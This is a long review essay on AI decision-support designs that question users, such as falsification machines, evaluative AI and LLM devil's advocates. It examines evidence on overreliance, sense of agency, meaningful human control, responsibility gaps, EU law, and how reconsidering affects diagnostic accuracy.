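In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person's income was above the median. Each participant judged four people based on 20 characteristics, such as age, education and working hours, and could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives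 a score of 0.25.

| What participants saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence for and against, on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The evaluative AI group had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The results on engagement are more discouraging for Miller's idea. Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence on both sides every time. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 for those with evaluative AI. Having the evidence laid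 out may have made people think less about the case themselves.

Le and colleagues had reported better results earlier that year. They asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on every option |
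|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |

Evidence on every option gave the best Brier score and took no longer than the other formats. But the researchers had chosen houses for which the model was wrong half the time, which makes resisting it more useful than usual. Compared with showing the prediction, evidence on every option reduced overreliance by 20.6 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6.6. If these rates also held for a better model, and everyone who resisted a wrong prediction found the right answer, the gains and losses would cancel out once the model was right about 76% of the time. The model in Kornowicz's experiment was right 75% of the time and the one in Benk and Miller's 70%, so it isn't very surprising that neither experiment showed a clear gain in accuracy.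 Many decision-support systems are more accurate than that, and withholding their recommendations could easily make decisions worse.

### Doctors who saw evidence on both sides

In *Let Me Think!* (2023), a study of orthopaedic X-ray diagnosis, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tested a design that keeps the AI's recommendation but shows it alongside two similar earlier cases. The AI had given the same advice in both, and the case it got wrong gave users a concrete reason to doubt the advice, which had been correct in the other. The design did not significantly improve accuracy, but more experienced users valued it highly. The Nijmegen group has cited the study as a sign that physicians like being made to reflect, and *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* adds that the physicians in the study were more confident in their final decisions.

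*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), a closely related study, gives more detail, including on confidence. Ten spine specialists and six orthopaedic trainees each looked for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. They first made a diagnosis on their own. The AI then showed them similar cases, some with the same diagnosis as theirs and some with the opposite one, but made no recommendation. The doctors then gave a final answer.

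Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not statistically significant. The doctors changed 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 mistakes and making 5 correct diagnoses wrong. If a change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The study had no group that took a second look without seeing similar cases, so the cases may not be responsible for the corrections. The increase in confidence mentioned in the paper's summary was small and also not significant.

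The trainees found the similar cases more useful than the specialists did, but none of the trainees became more accurate, while 60% of the specialists did. In *Let Me Think!*, the more experienced users particularly valued the support. Doctors' liking for reflection suggests they may be willing to use such a system, but it doesn't reliably show whether the system improves their decisions.

### Devil's advocates in group discussions

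Language models can write a counter-argument to almost any decision. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues tested this with groups that were also receiving recommendations from another AI. Some of the devil's advocates challenged that AI's recommendation, and others challenged the group's majority opinion. The researchers found signs that challenging the recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. Perceived workload usually did not rise much. An advocate that challenges the recommendation resembles a falsification machine if the group has accepted it. If the group has rejected it, the advocate supports the group's decision instead of questioning it.

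Later work has mostly concerned disagreement among people. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that an AI devil's advocate made them feel less alone in having a different opinion. Another doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. The paper proposes that moderate challenge could improve decisions and keep people willing to use the system, while too much could overload them and harm both. This hypothesis fits the lower satisfaction that Schweiger and colleagues found in groups with a human devil's advocate.

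*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes one condition in which a language model identifies the majority opinion and writes its own rebuttals, and another in which the person in the minority can also send the model counter-arguments privately. The model works these into its messages without revealing their source, so the group hears a member's sincere objections from a machine. If sincere dissent is powerful partly because people see that a colleague believes it, the second design may lose some of that power.

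*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes an LLM devil's advocate for groups choosing between job applicants. The model must identify the group's favourite, select a rival and give strong reasons for that rival in no more than 75 words. It must not invent facts or claim that some qualities matter more than others. These limits are sensible, but the model must also not reveal what type of intervention it is making, so participants could mistake a one-sided argument for a balanced opinion. A label such as "arguments for another candidate" would help prevent this.

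### Questions against statements

Fischer assumes that questions engage people more than explanations do. A fair test would give some people a question and others a statement containing the same information. For example, one doctor might read "This patient has no fever, which is unusual in flu", and another "This patient has no fever. Is that unusual in flu?" A third should only be told to look again, since a second look may help on its own.

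The experiment by Danry and colleagues on flawed reasoning comes closest to isolating the effect of asking, but the wording of its questions could also reveal the flaw. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares reflective questions with other kinds of support, such as showing the AI's confidence. It suggests that the questions made users think more critically about the AI's advice, but the kinds of support also contained different information, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking. The tests of evaluative AI and Cabitza's studies presented evidence as statements or examples and had no matching questions.

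One comparison in Kornowicz's experiment kept the content the same. One group saw the evidence immediately, and the other had to click to see it. If making people more active were enough to improve decisions, the second group should have done better. Its average score was worse, though not significantly. But clicking a button is much less active than answering a question, so the case for questions remains plausible and largely untested.

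### Relying on the second machine

A doctor who accepts a recommendation too easily may accept a counter-argument just as easily. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) call the usual format of decision support "Oracular", meaning it offers a single authoritative recommendation, often with a persuasive explanation. A fluent argument against the doctor's decision could act as another such recommendation, and she would then follow whichever system advised her last.

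Le and colleagues observed something close to this when they gave the same house-price task to another 95 people, who explained their answers. Those who saw evidence on every option relied more on that evidence and less on their own knowledge than the other groups did. For one house, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high. People still relied too much on the system when it gave no recommendation, because they followed its evidence instead. Showing them evidence for and against each price did not prevent this, because all of it came from the same mistaken model.

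Fluent prose may increase the risk. In the tutoring-decision experiment in *AI Knows Best?*, a written explanation of the AI's reasoning significantly increased overreliance, but highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, explained that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people can end up treating it as part of the evidence. A bad counter-argument may therefore be hardest to recognise for novices, who are the most likely to need counter-arguments.

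Written reasoning can also help people who can check it. According to LMU Munich, step-by-step explanations made physicians more likely to notice a language model's errors. A list of possible diagnoses, by contrast, could seem complete and discourage physicians from considering others. Evaluative AI could have the same effect when it narrows seven diagnoses to three.

Questions can also mislead a doctor, because she may take any question as a hint that she is wrong. But "Has the child had a fever?" prompts her to check with the child, while "The child has had no fever" can mislead her if the record is incomplete. A machine that states an objection should at least name the finding behind it so that the doctor can check that finding. Designers could measure the remaining risk by including some bad objections in a trial and counting how many correct decisions people abandon because of them.

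## Whether the decision was the person's own

After the software asks about fever, one doctor keeps her diagnosis of flu because she has taken the child's temperature, and another keeps it because the waiting room is full. Both press the same button, so the software logs the same response. The Nijmegen group wants its machine to encourage real thought, so a test of the machine has to find out why each doctor kept the diagnosis.

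When the group published its first prototype, it suggested that researchers evaluate the machine by asking users afterwards how far they agree with five statements, including "The diagnosis was a conscious decision." The prototype never displays this statement. It asks only "Are you sure?" or whether the user has considered a particular fact.

"Conscious" can mean several things here. Any doctor who is paying attention knows she is making a diagnosis, so in one sense nearly every decision is conscious. In a stricter sense, a decision is conscious only if the doctor weighed reasons for and against it. The participants in van Eerdt's pilot read the statement in Dutch, where *bewust* can mean either "aware" or "deliberate". A doctor could also consciously decide to rely completely on the software's recommendation, and then truthfully give the statement the top rating.

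### Questions during the decision and statements after it

Van Eerdt claims that a falsification machine "can check whether the user made a conscious decision", but the questions he wrote for it are all about the cases. If a participant attributed a woman's weight loss to colon cancer, the machine asked whether that would explain her constant thirst. If the participant chose an overactive thyroid, it pointed out that only 2 in 1,000 people have the condition. In the case of the woman who shot two robbers, participants who wanted to drop all charges had to consider whether they had given enough weight to her carrying the gun loaded.

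Another thesis called *Falsification Machines*, by Beukenkamp (2021), used games of blackjack. After a player's first choice, the machine produced two questions meant to make the player more aware of the decision. Questions about the cards can serve that purpose without mentioning awareness.

One of the group's general examples, asking what role a certain piece of data played in the conclusion, comes closest to a question about the person's own thinking. A doctor who can't say what role the child's temperature played may realise that she never thought about it. Asking her directly whether the decision was conscious would achieve much less, because a doctor in a hurry would say yes, as she would to "Are you sure?"

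The statements that users rate afterwards also have problems. Participants in the pilot rated each one from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree).

| Statement | What van Eerdt wanted to measure | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| I made my diagnosis completely independently | Control | A doctor who made sensible use of good advice has to disagree |
| The diagnosis was a conscious decision | Conscious awareness | She may have consciously decided to follow the software |
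| I am responsible for what my actions might bring about | Conscious awareness | Doctors are responsible for their diagnoses however they reach them |
| The diagnosis support system has influenced my answer | Reliance on the system | She may not have noticed the influence |
| The question from the falsification machine has influenced my answer | Influence of the machine | It is unclear whether a question that confirmed her answer counts |

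Van Eerdt combined the first three statements into a score for sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who controls an action or decision. Independence counts for half the score, and the other two count for a quarter each. A participant who rated independence 4 and the other two 6 would score 5.

This score could fall when the machine works as intended. If a good counter-question leads a doctor to drop a wrong diagnosis, she has not decided "completely independently", so an honest answer lowers her score. Van Eerdt treats influence from the decision-support system as a sign of possible overreliance and influence from the falsification machine as a good thing. But a doctor can be influenced without losing control of her decision, as when a laboratory result helps her make a better diagnosis.

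The statements draw on the Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal, Oren, Dar and Eitam published in 2017. Its 13 statements measure people's general beliefs about how much control they have over what they do, so they need adapting to measure agency over one diagnosis. Some describe having control and others describe lacking it, which helps to identify people who agree with everything. Van Eerdt explains this precaution, but his own agency score uses only statements that describe having control. He also warns that the word "responsibility" could bias answers, but includes a statement with "responsible" in it. Average agreement that the decision was conscious was between 5.3 and 6.25 in every group and case, with or without the machine, which leaves little room for improvement.

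### How well people can judge their own thinking

A better set of statements would still depend on people knowing how they reached a decision, and classic experiments cast doubt on whether they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe people who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

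Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, a doctor could easily defend a diagnosis that came from the software and believe it was her own.

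People can also feel in control when they are not. In an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley (1999), a participant and an accomplice of the researchers moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. On some trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop at a particular object. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they had heard the object's name a few seconds earlier. Thinking of the object just before the stop apparently made the stop feel like their own doing.

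This is a problem for a falsification machine, because the machine puts thoughts about the case into the doctor's mind just before she confirms her answer. She might then feel more strongly that the decision was hers, even if those thoughts had no effect on it. Researchers could test this by asking some participants about an irrelevant fact, such as the patient's postcode. If their sense of agency rose as much as it did with a good counter-question, the questionnaire would be measuring the experience of being questioned.

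Self-reports can still be useful. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what is currently on their minds fairly accurately, but are less reliable when they have to explain or reconstruct their thinking. It is therefore better to ask doctors which findings they looked at before deciding than whether the decision was conscious, and a researcher can compare their answers with what they opened on the screen. The engagement scale that Fischer and Schraffenberger proposed in 2025 is closer to this approach because it includes items on activities such as comparing options, but it too needs checking against behaviour.

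### Comparing people's reflection with their opinion of it

In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind and developed PROBE, a method for analysing what people write about a decision they have yet to make. Forty people each picked a major life decision, such as whether to have children or whether to buy or rent a home, and wrote down their thoughts for a chatbot that did little more than introduce the topic and encourage detail. The study is about unaided reflection, since it used no decision-support system or counter-questions.

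Coders sorted each thought into one of seven categories: beliefs, difficulties, experiences, feelings, intentions, insights from the past, and other people's perspectives. "Breadth" was the number of categories a person used, and "depth" was the share of their thoughts that came with some reasoning. One participant's remark that the housing market is very expensive counted as a difficulty without reasoning. The same participant also said that renting with pets is hard because many landlords refuse them, which counted as a difficulty with reasoning.

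People used 3.2 of the seven categories on average, and nobody used all seven. About 80% elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet on a five-point scale, they rated their own reflection an average of 3.9 for breadth and 4.0 for depth. One participant justified her high ratings by citing two considerations, money and her husband's feelings. Only a few mentioned limits to their thinking, such as having considered only their own point of view.

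Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that people overestimated how broad and deep their reflection was. That may be right, but the two measures are hard to compare. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't imply that someone used a certain number of categories, and a person who has known for years that she doesn't want children may need only one. Participants also spent a median of about 15 minutes on the whole study, including questionnaires, and may have thought of more than they typed. They were paid online workers, so they also had some reason to praise their own effort. It is safer to conclude that people who rate their reflection highly may still have left a good deal out, and are unlikely to mention it.

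That makes a high rating for "conscious decision" weak evidence. It also supports the idea of an outside prompt, and 80% of the participants said they would have liked help from the chatbot, mainly to find things they had overlooked. PROBE would be too slow for routine use in a clinic, because doctors would have to write out their thoughts and coders would have to sort them. Researchers could use a similar method in an experiment, with categories suited to diagnosis, such as findings against the diagnosis, alternatives and missing tests. They would have to collect the doctors' thoughts before the final decision, since people asked for their reasons afterwards may construct a justification.

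#### Decision time and indirect measures of agency

Decision time is much easier to record, but slow decisions are not always thoughtful. A falsification machine also lengthens every decision because reading a question takes time.

Van Eerdt also describes two indirect measures of agency that avoid questionnaires. In "intentional binding", people perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. In "sensory attenuation", sensations that people produce themselves feel weaker than those that others produce. Both measures suit simple actions, such as pressing a key to produce a tone. They are less helpful for a diagnosis whose effects appear days or weeks later. They also measure a sense of agency, which can differ from actual control.

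In a student thesis, *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making*, Alhashime (2021) reports an apparent increase in control in a small sample. Van der Drift, in another student thesis, reports a trend towards more meaningful human control. If these findings rest on how people felt, they don't show whether the decisions themselves changed.

### What makes human control meaningful

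The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in each shot, but few people would call that control. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation ("tracking"). Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it ("tracing").

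The tracking and tracing conditions are adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's (1998) account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. In the case of the child with abdominal pain, tracking requires that the diagnosis would change if there were good reason, for instance if the child turned out to have bruises. Tracing requires that someone, such as the doctor, understood enough about the software and the case to answer for the result.

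Van Eerdt shows how hard this is to judge in practice. He writes that a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice still has meaningful human control, although she also overrelies on the system. But he later writes that a doctor who gives too much weight to the advice no longer makes the decision at all. In his experiment, he counts tracking as satisfied because participants could change their answers, and tracing because they could click for medical and legal explanations. But a doctor who would approve a diagnosis of flu whatever the child's symptoms were could also change her answer, even though her decisions don't respond to reasons.

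Van Eerdt says there is no established way to measure either condition, but experimenters could test tracking by changing one thing at a time. Suppose 100 doctors read about the same child, who has no fever. The system recommends a diagnosis of flu to half of them and a diagnosis of a cold to the other half. If 80% of the first group choose flu and 30% of the second group do, the recommendation has shifted the share choosing flu by 50 percentage points. The experimenters could repeat this with a falsification machine and see whether the shift shrinks. They could also keep the recommendation the same and vary whether the child has a fever. If the machine improves tracking, the fever should affect the doctors' decisions more than it does without the machine.

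The result would show whether the decisions depended on the facts of the case, which a rating of how conscious a decision felt would not. It would not show whether a particular doctor had thought about a particular child. The aim would not be to remove all of the recommendation's influence, since a good recommendation is itself a reason.

### How questioning might close a responsibility gap

Veluwenkamp, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The January 2021 thesis *Falsification Machines* warned that growing reliance on AI makes these gaps grow, so they were part of the case for a falsification machine from the beginning. Haselager and colleagues are concerned with "culpability gaps", in which someone follows a wrong recommendation and it is hard to find anyone who deserves the blame.

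The group does not set its argument out in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a decision only if they had enough control over it.
2. A doctor who approves recommendations without thinking lacks that control, even though she formally makes the decision.
3. The software's developers did not make the decision either, and may have been unable to foresee the error.
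4. If the recommendation is wrong and a patient suffers, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.
5. A counter-question makes the doctor examine her reasons before the decision is final.
6. The decision then reflects her own reasons, so she can fairly answer for it and the gap closes.

The third and fourth steps are open to dispute. We often blame people for not paying attention, and a doctor who could easily have checked a recommendation but didn't may be negligent. A hospital that bought unsuitable software, or gave its doctors two minutes per patient, may also deserve blame. The gap is most plausible when everyone behaved reasonably, such as when a conscientious doctor's attention faded after hours of supervising a system that was nearly always right.

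The fifth step is an empirical claim, and a counter-question may not make anyone think. Even when it does, it usually covers only one fact. A doctor may think hard about whether the child has a fever and never consider appendicitis, and then she has controlled only part of what went wrong.

Van Eerdt tries to reach the last step more directly, by arguing that users who have faced a question can't claim that they only followed the system's recommendation, and therefore gain control. The first claim may be true, but the second doesn't follow, because someone can lose an excuse without gaining control. If the doctor had no way to discover the error, she had no more control after the question than before it.

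*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which is being able to give reasons for what one did, from forward-looking responsibility, which is using one's reasons to steer what happens next. A stored question and answer may be useful for the first, but the child benefits only from the second, which requires the doctor to have actually thought about the question and been able to act on it.

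Haselager and colleagues also concede that their machine could create new gaps in responsibility, because its designers become part of the decision. If it asks about fever and draws the doctor's attention away from a more serious symptom, the designers may share responsibility for the result. The group proposes keeping the machine simple enough to understand, which would make it easier to find out why it asked a particular question. Someone would still have to decide who is responsible for a misleading one.

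### When the record of a question is used as blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

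A falsification machine could make this worse by producing a record. Suppose the software suggests that a child has flu, and the machine asks whether the child has had a fever. The doctor says yes and keeps the diagnosis, but the child has appendicitis, which can also cause a fever. The log shows that the machine questioned the diagnosis and the doctor stood by it, but not that she had four minutes for the consultation, that the question pointed away from the real problem, or that the software was known to do badly with young children. An investigator could think she had ignored a warning.

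Hindsight adds to the unfairness. If doctors are usually right and the machine questions every decision, they will usually be right to keep their original answer. But an investigation will usually look only at the cases where keeping it was a mistake, and every log in those cases contains a question that the doctor appears to have dismissed.

Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect. He argued that requiring oversight anyway can make a faulty system look safe, and that it shifts responsibility from the institutions that chose the system to the staff who operate it. A hospital might likewise defend a poor decision-support system by saying that a second machine makes its doctors reflect.

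Green's own proposal suggests a reply. He wants institutions to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. For a falsification machine, this would mean testing it with known errors before anyone relies on it. If doctors in the test caught only a quarter of a certain kind of error despite the questions, the hospital could not reasonably blame an individual doctor for missing one. It would have to improve the system, add another safeguard or stop using the software for such cases.

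The hospital should also answer for what it controls, such as staffing and time, and the developers should answer for faults they knew about or should have found. Doctors need more options than keeping or changing their answer. A button for requesting a test or a colleague's opinion would let them act on a doubt they can't resolve alone. Haselager and colleagues agree that the machine belongs to a wider system of people and institutions and should not be a mere "technological fix".

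With these protections, a log could even help the doctor by showing that the software recommended a flu diagnosis and that the machine's questions never covered appendicitis. The objection is therefore mainly about how institutions use the machine, but it also shows that asking someone a question is not enough to make them responsible for the outcome.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. When the exception is a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

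Article 22 concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it matters whether a human had a real part in the decision. Haselager and colleagues suggest using a reflection machine for Dutch assessments of work disability, of which there were 155,900 in 2020. If software refused a benefit by itself, Article 22 would clearly be relevant. If a doctor approved every refusal without reading the file, it would be doubtful whether a human had really decided. On a similar problem, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A falsification machine might help to show that the doctor's part was more than a formality, but only if the doctor's answers affected the outcome.

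The EU's AI Act deals with the design of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. This last requirement is closest to the purpose of a falsification machine, but it concerns awareness, so a developer might try to meet it with training or an on-screen warning. By contrast, a question about fever could reduce a doctor's overreliance without mentioning it.

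These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in courts and in decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

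Haselager and colleagues derive design requirements for their machine from these laws. They say it "precisely captures" an idea from the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, that of a tool for challenging an AI system. But those guidelines are not binding, and neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires a machine that asks questions, so a hospital could comply without one. Under the AI Act, a hospital that installed one would still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

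## What reconsidering does to accuracy

Reconsidering a decision can correct a mistake, but it can also lead someone to give up a right answer. Which happens more often depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with, because the more that were right, the fewer mistakes there are to correct and the more right answers there are to lose.

Let a be the share of decisions that are right before the question, r the share of wrong answers that people then correct, and w the share of right answers that they spoil. Correcting wrong answers adds (1 − a)r to accuracy, and spoiling right ones subtracts aw:

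change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − aw

Suppose that when doctors reconsider their answers, they correct 30% of the wrong ones and make 5% of the right ones wrong. If 80% of their first answers are right, then in 100 decisions they correct 6 of their 20 mistakes and introduce 4 new ones, so accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If 95% of their first answers are right, they correct an average of 1.5 of their 5 mistakes and introduce 4.75 new ones, so accuracy falls by 3.25 points.

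Setting the change to zero gives r/(r + w), the accuracy at which a second look makes no difference. With these rates, it is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Questions improve the accuracy of people who are right less often than that and reduce it for people who are right more often.

Many doctors probably work above that level. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, reviewers of 2,057 consultations in English general practice found a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 of them, or 4.3%. If all the other decisions were right, the doctors would have to correct mistakes at more than 22 times the rate at which they spoiled right answers for reconsidering to improve accuracy. With r at 30%, w would have to stay below about 1.3%. *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*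 (2025) cites higher error rates of 5% to 15%. At 5%, r would have to be about 19 times w, and at 15%, about 6 times. Reviewers can also miss errors that left no trace in the records, and more hidden errors would lower the required ratio.

The formula applies only to the decisions that the machine questions, so a selective trigger can turn a net loss into a net gain. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of timing, doctors get 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and the machine questions 40 of their 50 mistakes and 190 of their right answers. If r is 30% and w is 5%, the doctors would correct 12 mistakes and spoil 9.5 right answers, a net gain of 2.5. If the machine questioned all 1,000 decisions, they would correct 15 mistakes and spoil 47.5 right answers, a net loss of 32.5.

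Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If a corrected mistake means catching appendicitis, and a spoiled answer means an unnecessary scan, a hospital might value one correction as much as ten avoided scans. On that scale, for every 100 decisions, the doctors who are right 95% of the time gain the equivalent of 15 avoided scans and add 4.75 unnecessary ones, so the questions would be worth asking even though they lower accuracy.

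### Doctors who changed their own answers

*Blink or Think* (Hess, Lipner and colleagues, 2014) analysed keystroke records from 500 residents (doctors in specialist training) who took an American certification exam in internal medicine. Residents changed their answers to 12% of the exam's 80 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, or about ten each. Changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong.

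If that ratio describes the number of changes, as seems likely, the residents gained from changing answers. With exactly two corrections for each spoiled answer and no other changes, a typical resident would have corrected 6.4 answers and spoiled 3.2, a gain of 4 percentage points. The real gain must have been smaller, since some changes surely replaced one wrong answer with another. In an earlier analysis of the same exam, Graber, Hess and colleagues (2012) reported that the favourable ratio did not hold for low-ability residents answering complex questions.

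These residents chose which answers to change, presumably ones they already doubted. A machine that questions every decision would also question answers people feel sure of, and the exam results don't show what would happen to those. The results are better evidence for acting on one's own doubts than for being questioned by someone or something else.

People also miss most of their mistakes when they reconsider. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) describes an experiment in which residents diagnosed a set of cases quickly and were then told to reconsider every diagnosis carefully. Their average score was only 1.20 out of 2, yet they revised just 8% of their diagnoses. The revised diagnoses improved, but the average for all cases rose only to 1.22. The residents spent 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second time, so most of them evidently did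 little careful reconsidering. An instruction that people ignore is unlikely to change many answers, whether right or wrong.

### Structured reflection

Mamede, Schmidt and other researchers have tested a much more demanding procedure. A doctor reads a case and quickly writes down the most likely diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect with that diagnosis but that are missing from the case. Next she lists alternative diagnoses, analyses each in the same way and makes a final decision. If a patient with suspected flu has no fever, listing the missing findings should make her notice this, just as a falsification machine's question about fever should. But she has to notice it herself, and she is given no recommendation to accept or reject.

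*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) tested this kind of reflection with 42 residents in Brazil and 16 cases. It improved diagnoses of complex cases and made no difference in simple ones. This fits the formula, since doctors who get nearly all simple cases right have few mistakes to correct. Mamede and Schmidt review two studies of complex cases in which accuracy rose by around 40% or more, apparently a relative gain, such as a rise from 30% to 42%. They also report that students gained nothing on cases far beyond their knowledge. A student who has never heard of a disease can't arrive at it by thinking harder, so r is close to zero however many mistakes there are.

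The experiments closest to overreliance concern "availability bias", the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily. Doctors who had recently encountered a disease were more likely to diagnose it in patients who had a different illness with similar symptoms. Structured reflection restored their accuracy to the level they reached in cases without this influence. None of these experiments used a decision-support system, but a wrong recommendation may work similarly, by drawing the doctor's attention to a diagnosis they know enough to reject. Mistakes of this kind are probably the ones a counter-question is most likely to correct.

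Earlier reviews favour guided reflection. In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. They pooled the studies on guided reflection and found a small to moderate improvement, with an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). Methodological problems kept them from calculating an effect for any other strategy. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) report that guided reflection was also the most consistently successful method in their earlier review, across five studies.

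A new trial by Lambe and colleagues had a different result. They gave 186 medical students four written cases. One group wrote down a first impression, while the others also worked through a reflection table with space for either two or six alternative diagnoses. The students who reflected corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but changed 40 right ones to wrong ones.

The reported averages allow a rough estimate of r and w. The table below compares these estimates with the worked example and the spine X-ray study by Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, in which doctors looked at similar cases before deciding again.

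| | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected (r) | Right answers spoiled (w) | A second look helps below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% or 95% | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Doctors reading spine X-rays | 79% | 18% | 2% | 89% |
| Students using reflection tables | 47% | 14% | 21% | 40% |

The students' first impressions were wrong more than half the time, but their accuracy still fell because they changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones. The numbers are small, and a split of 30 to 40 could easily be due to chance. Accuracy went from 47% for first impressions to 42% with the short table and 41% with the long one. These differences were not significant either.

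Students who reflected listed the correct diagnosis about 70% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time. Some gap is expected, since several guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer. But because students often had the right diagnosis in mind and didn't choose it, a counter-question that only brings up an alternative may do little for a novice. Asking about a finding that separates the alternative from the chosen diagnosis would probably help more.

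Students whose table had room for six alternatives produced about three on average, and were no more accurate than those with room for two. Lambe and colleagues suggest that reflection may not have improved accuracy because students already think analytically when they give a "first impression". Experienced doctors, who recognise many illnesses quickly, might gain more from checking themselves.

### General instructions and specific prompts

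Mamede and Schmidt reviewed 31 experiments and other empirical studies, and offer an explanation for the conflicting results. Reflection seems to help when it comes after an initial diagnosis and makes the doctor examine evidence from the case. General advice to be careful helps much less. In two studies, for example, residents told to take their time and consider all the data from the start spent only about 20 seconds longer on each case than residents told to be quick, and were no more accurate.

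Several comparisons support this explanation. Doctors who checked their readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) became more accurate only if they had a checklist of features to examine. In another experiment, medical students improved when they used a checklist about the illness, but not when they used one about their own thinking, which included whether they had considered "the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking". This is a reason to prefer questions about the case, such as "Has the child had a fever?", to questions about the decision-maker's thinking, such as "What are you taking for granted?", at least when accuracy is the aim.

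In a third experiment, residents examined the heart and lungs of a simulated patient. They corrected mistakes with a checklist only if they were allowed to examine the simulator again. A falsification machine that asked about a heart murmur after the patient had gone home would likewise be of little use, because the doctor couldn't go back and listen.

Mamede and Schmidt see two ways specific prompts might work. People may be less likely to skip a check when told what to check. Or the evidence may change how they understand the case by drawing attention to a finding they overlooked. If only the first were true, any question that people couldn't easily skip would work. The choice of question matters much more under the second explanation, which also fits the failure of the checklist about thinking.

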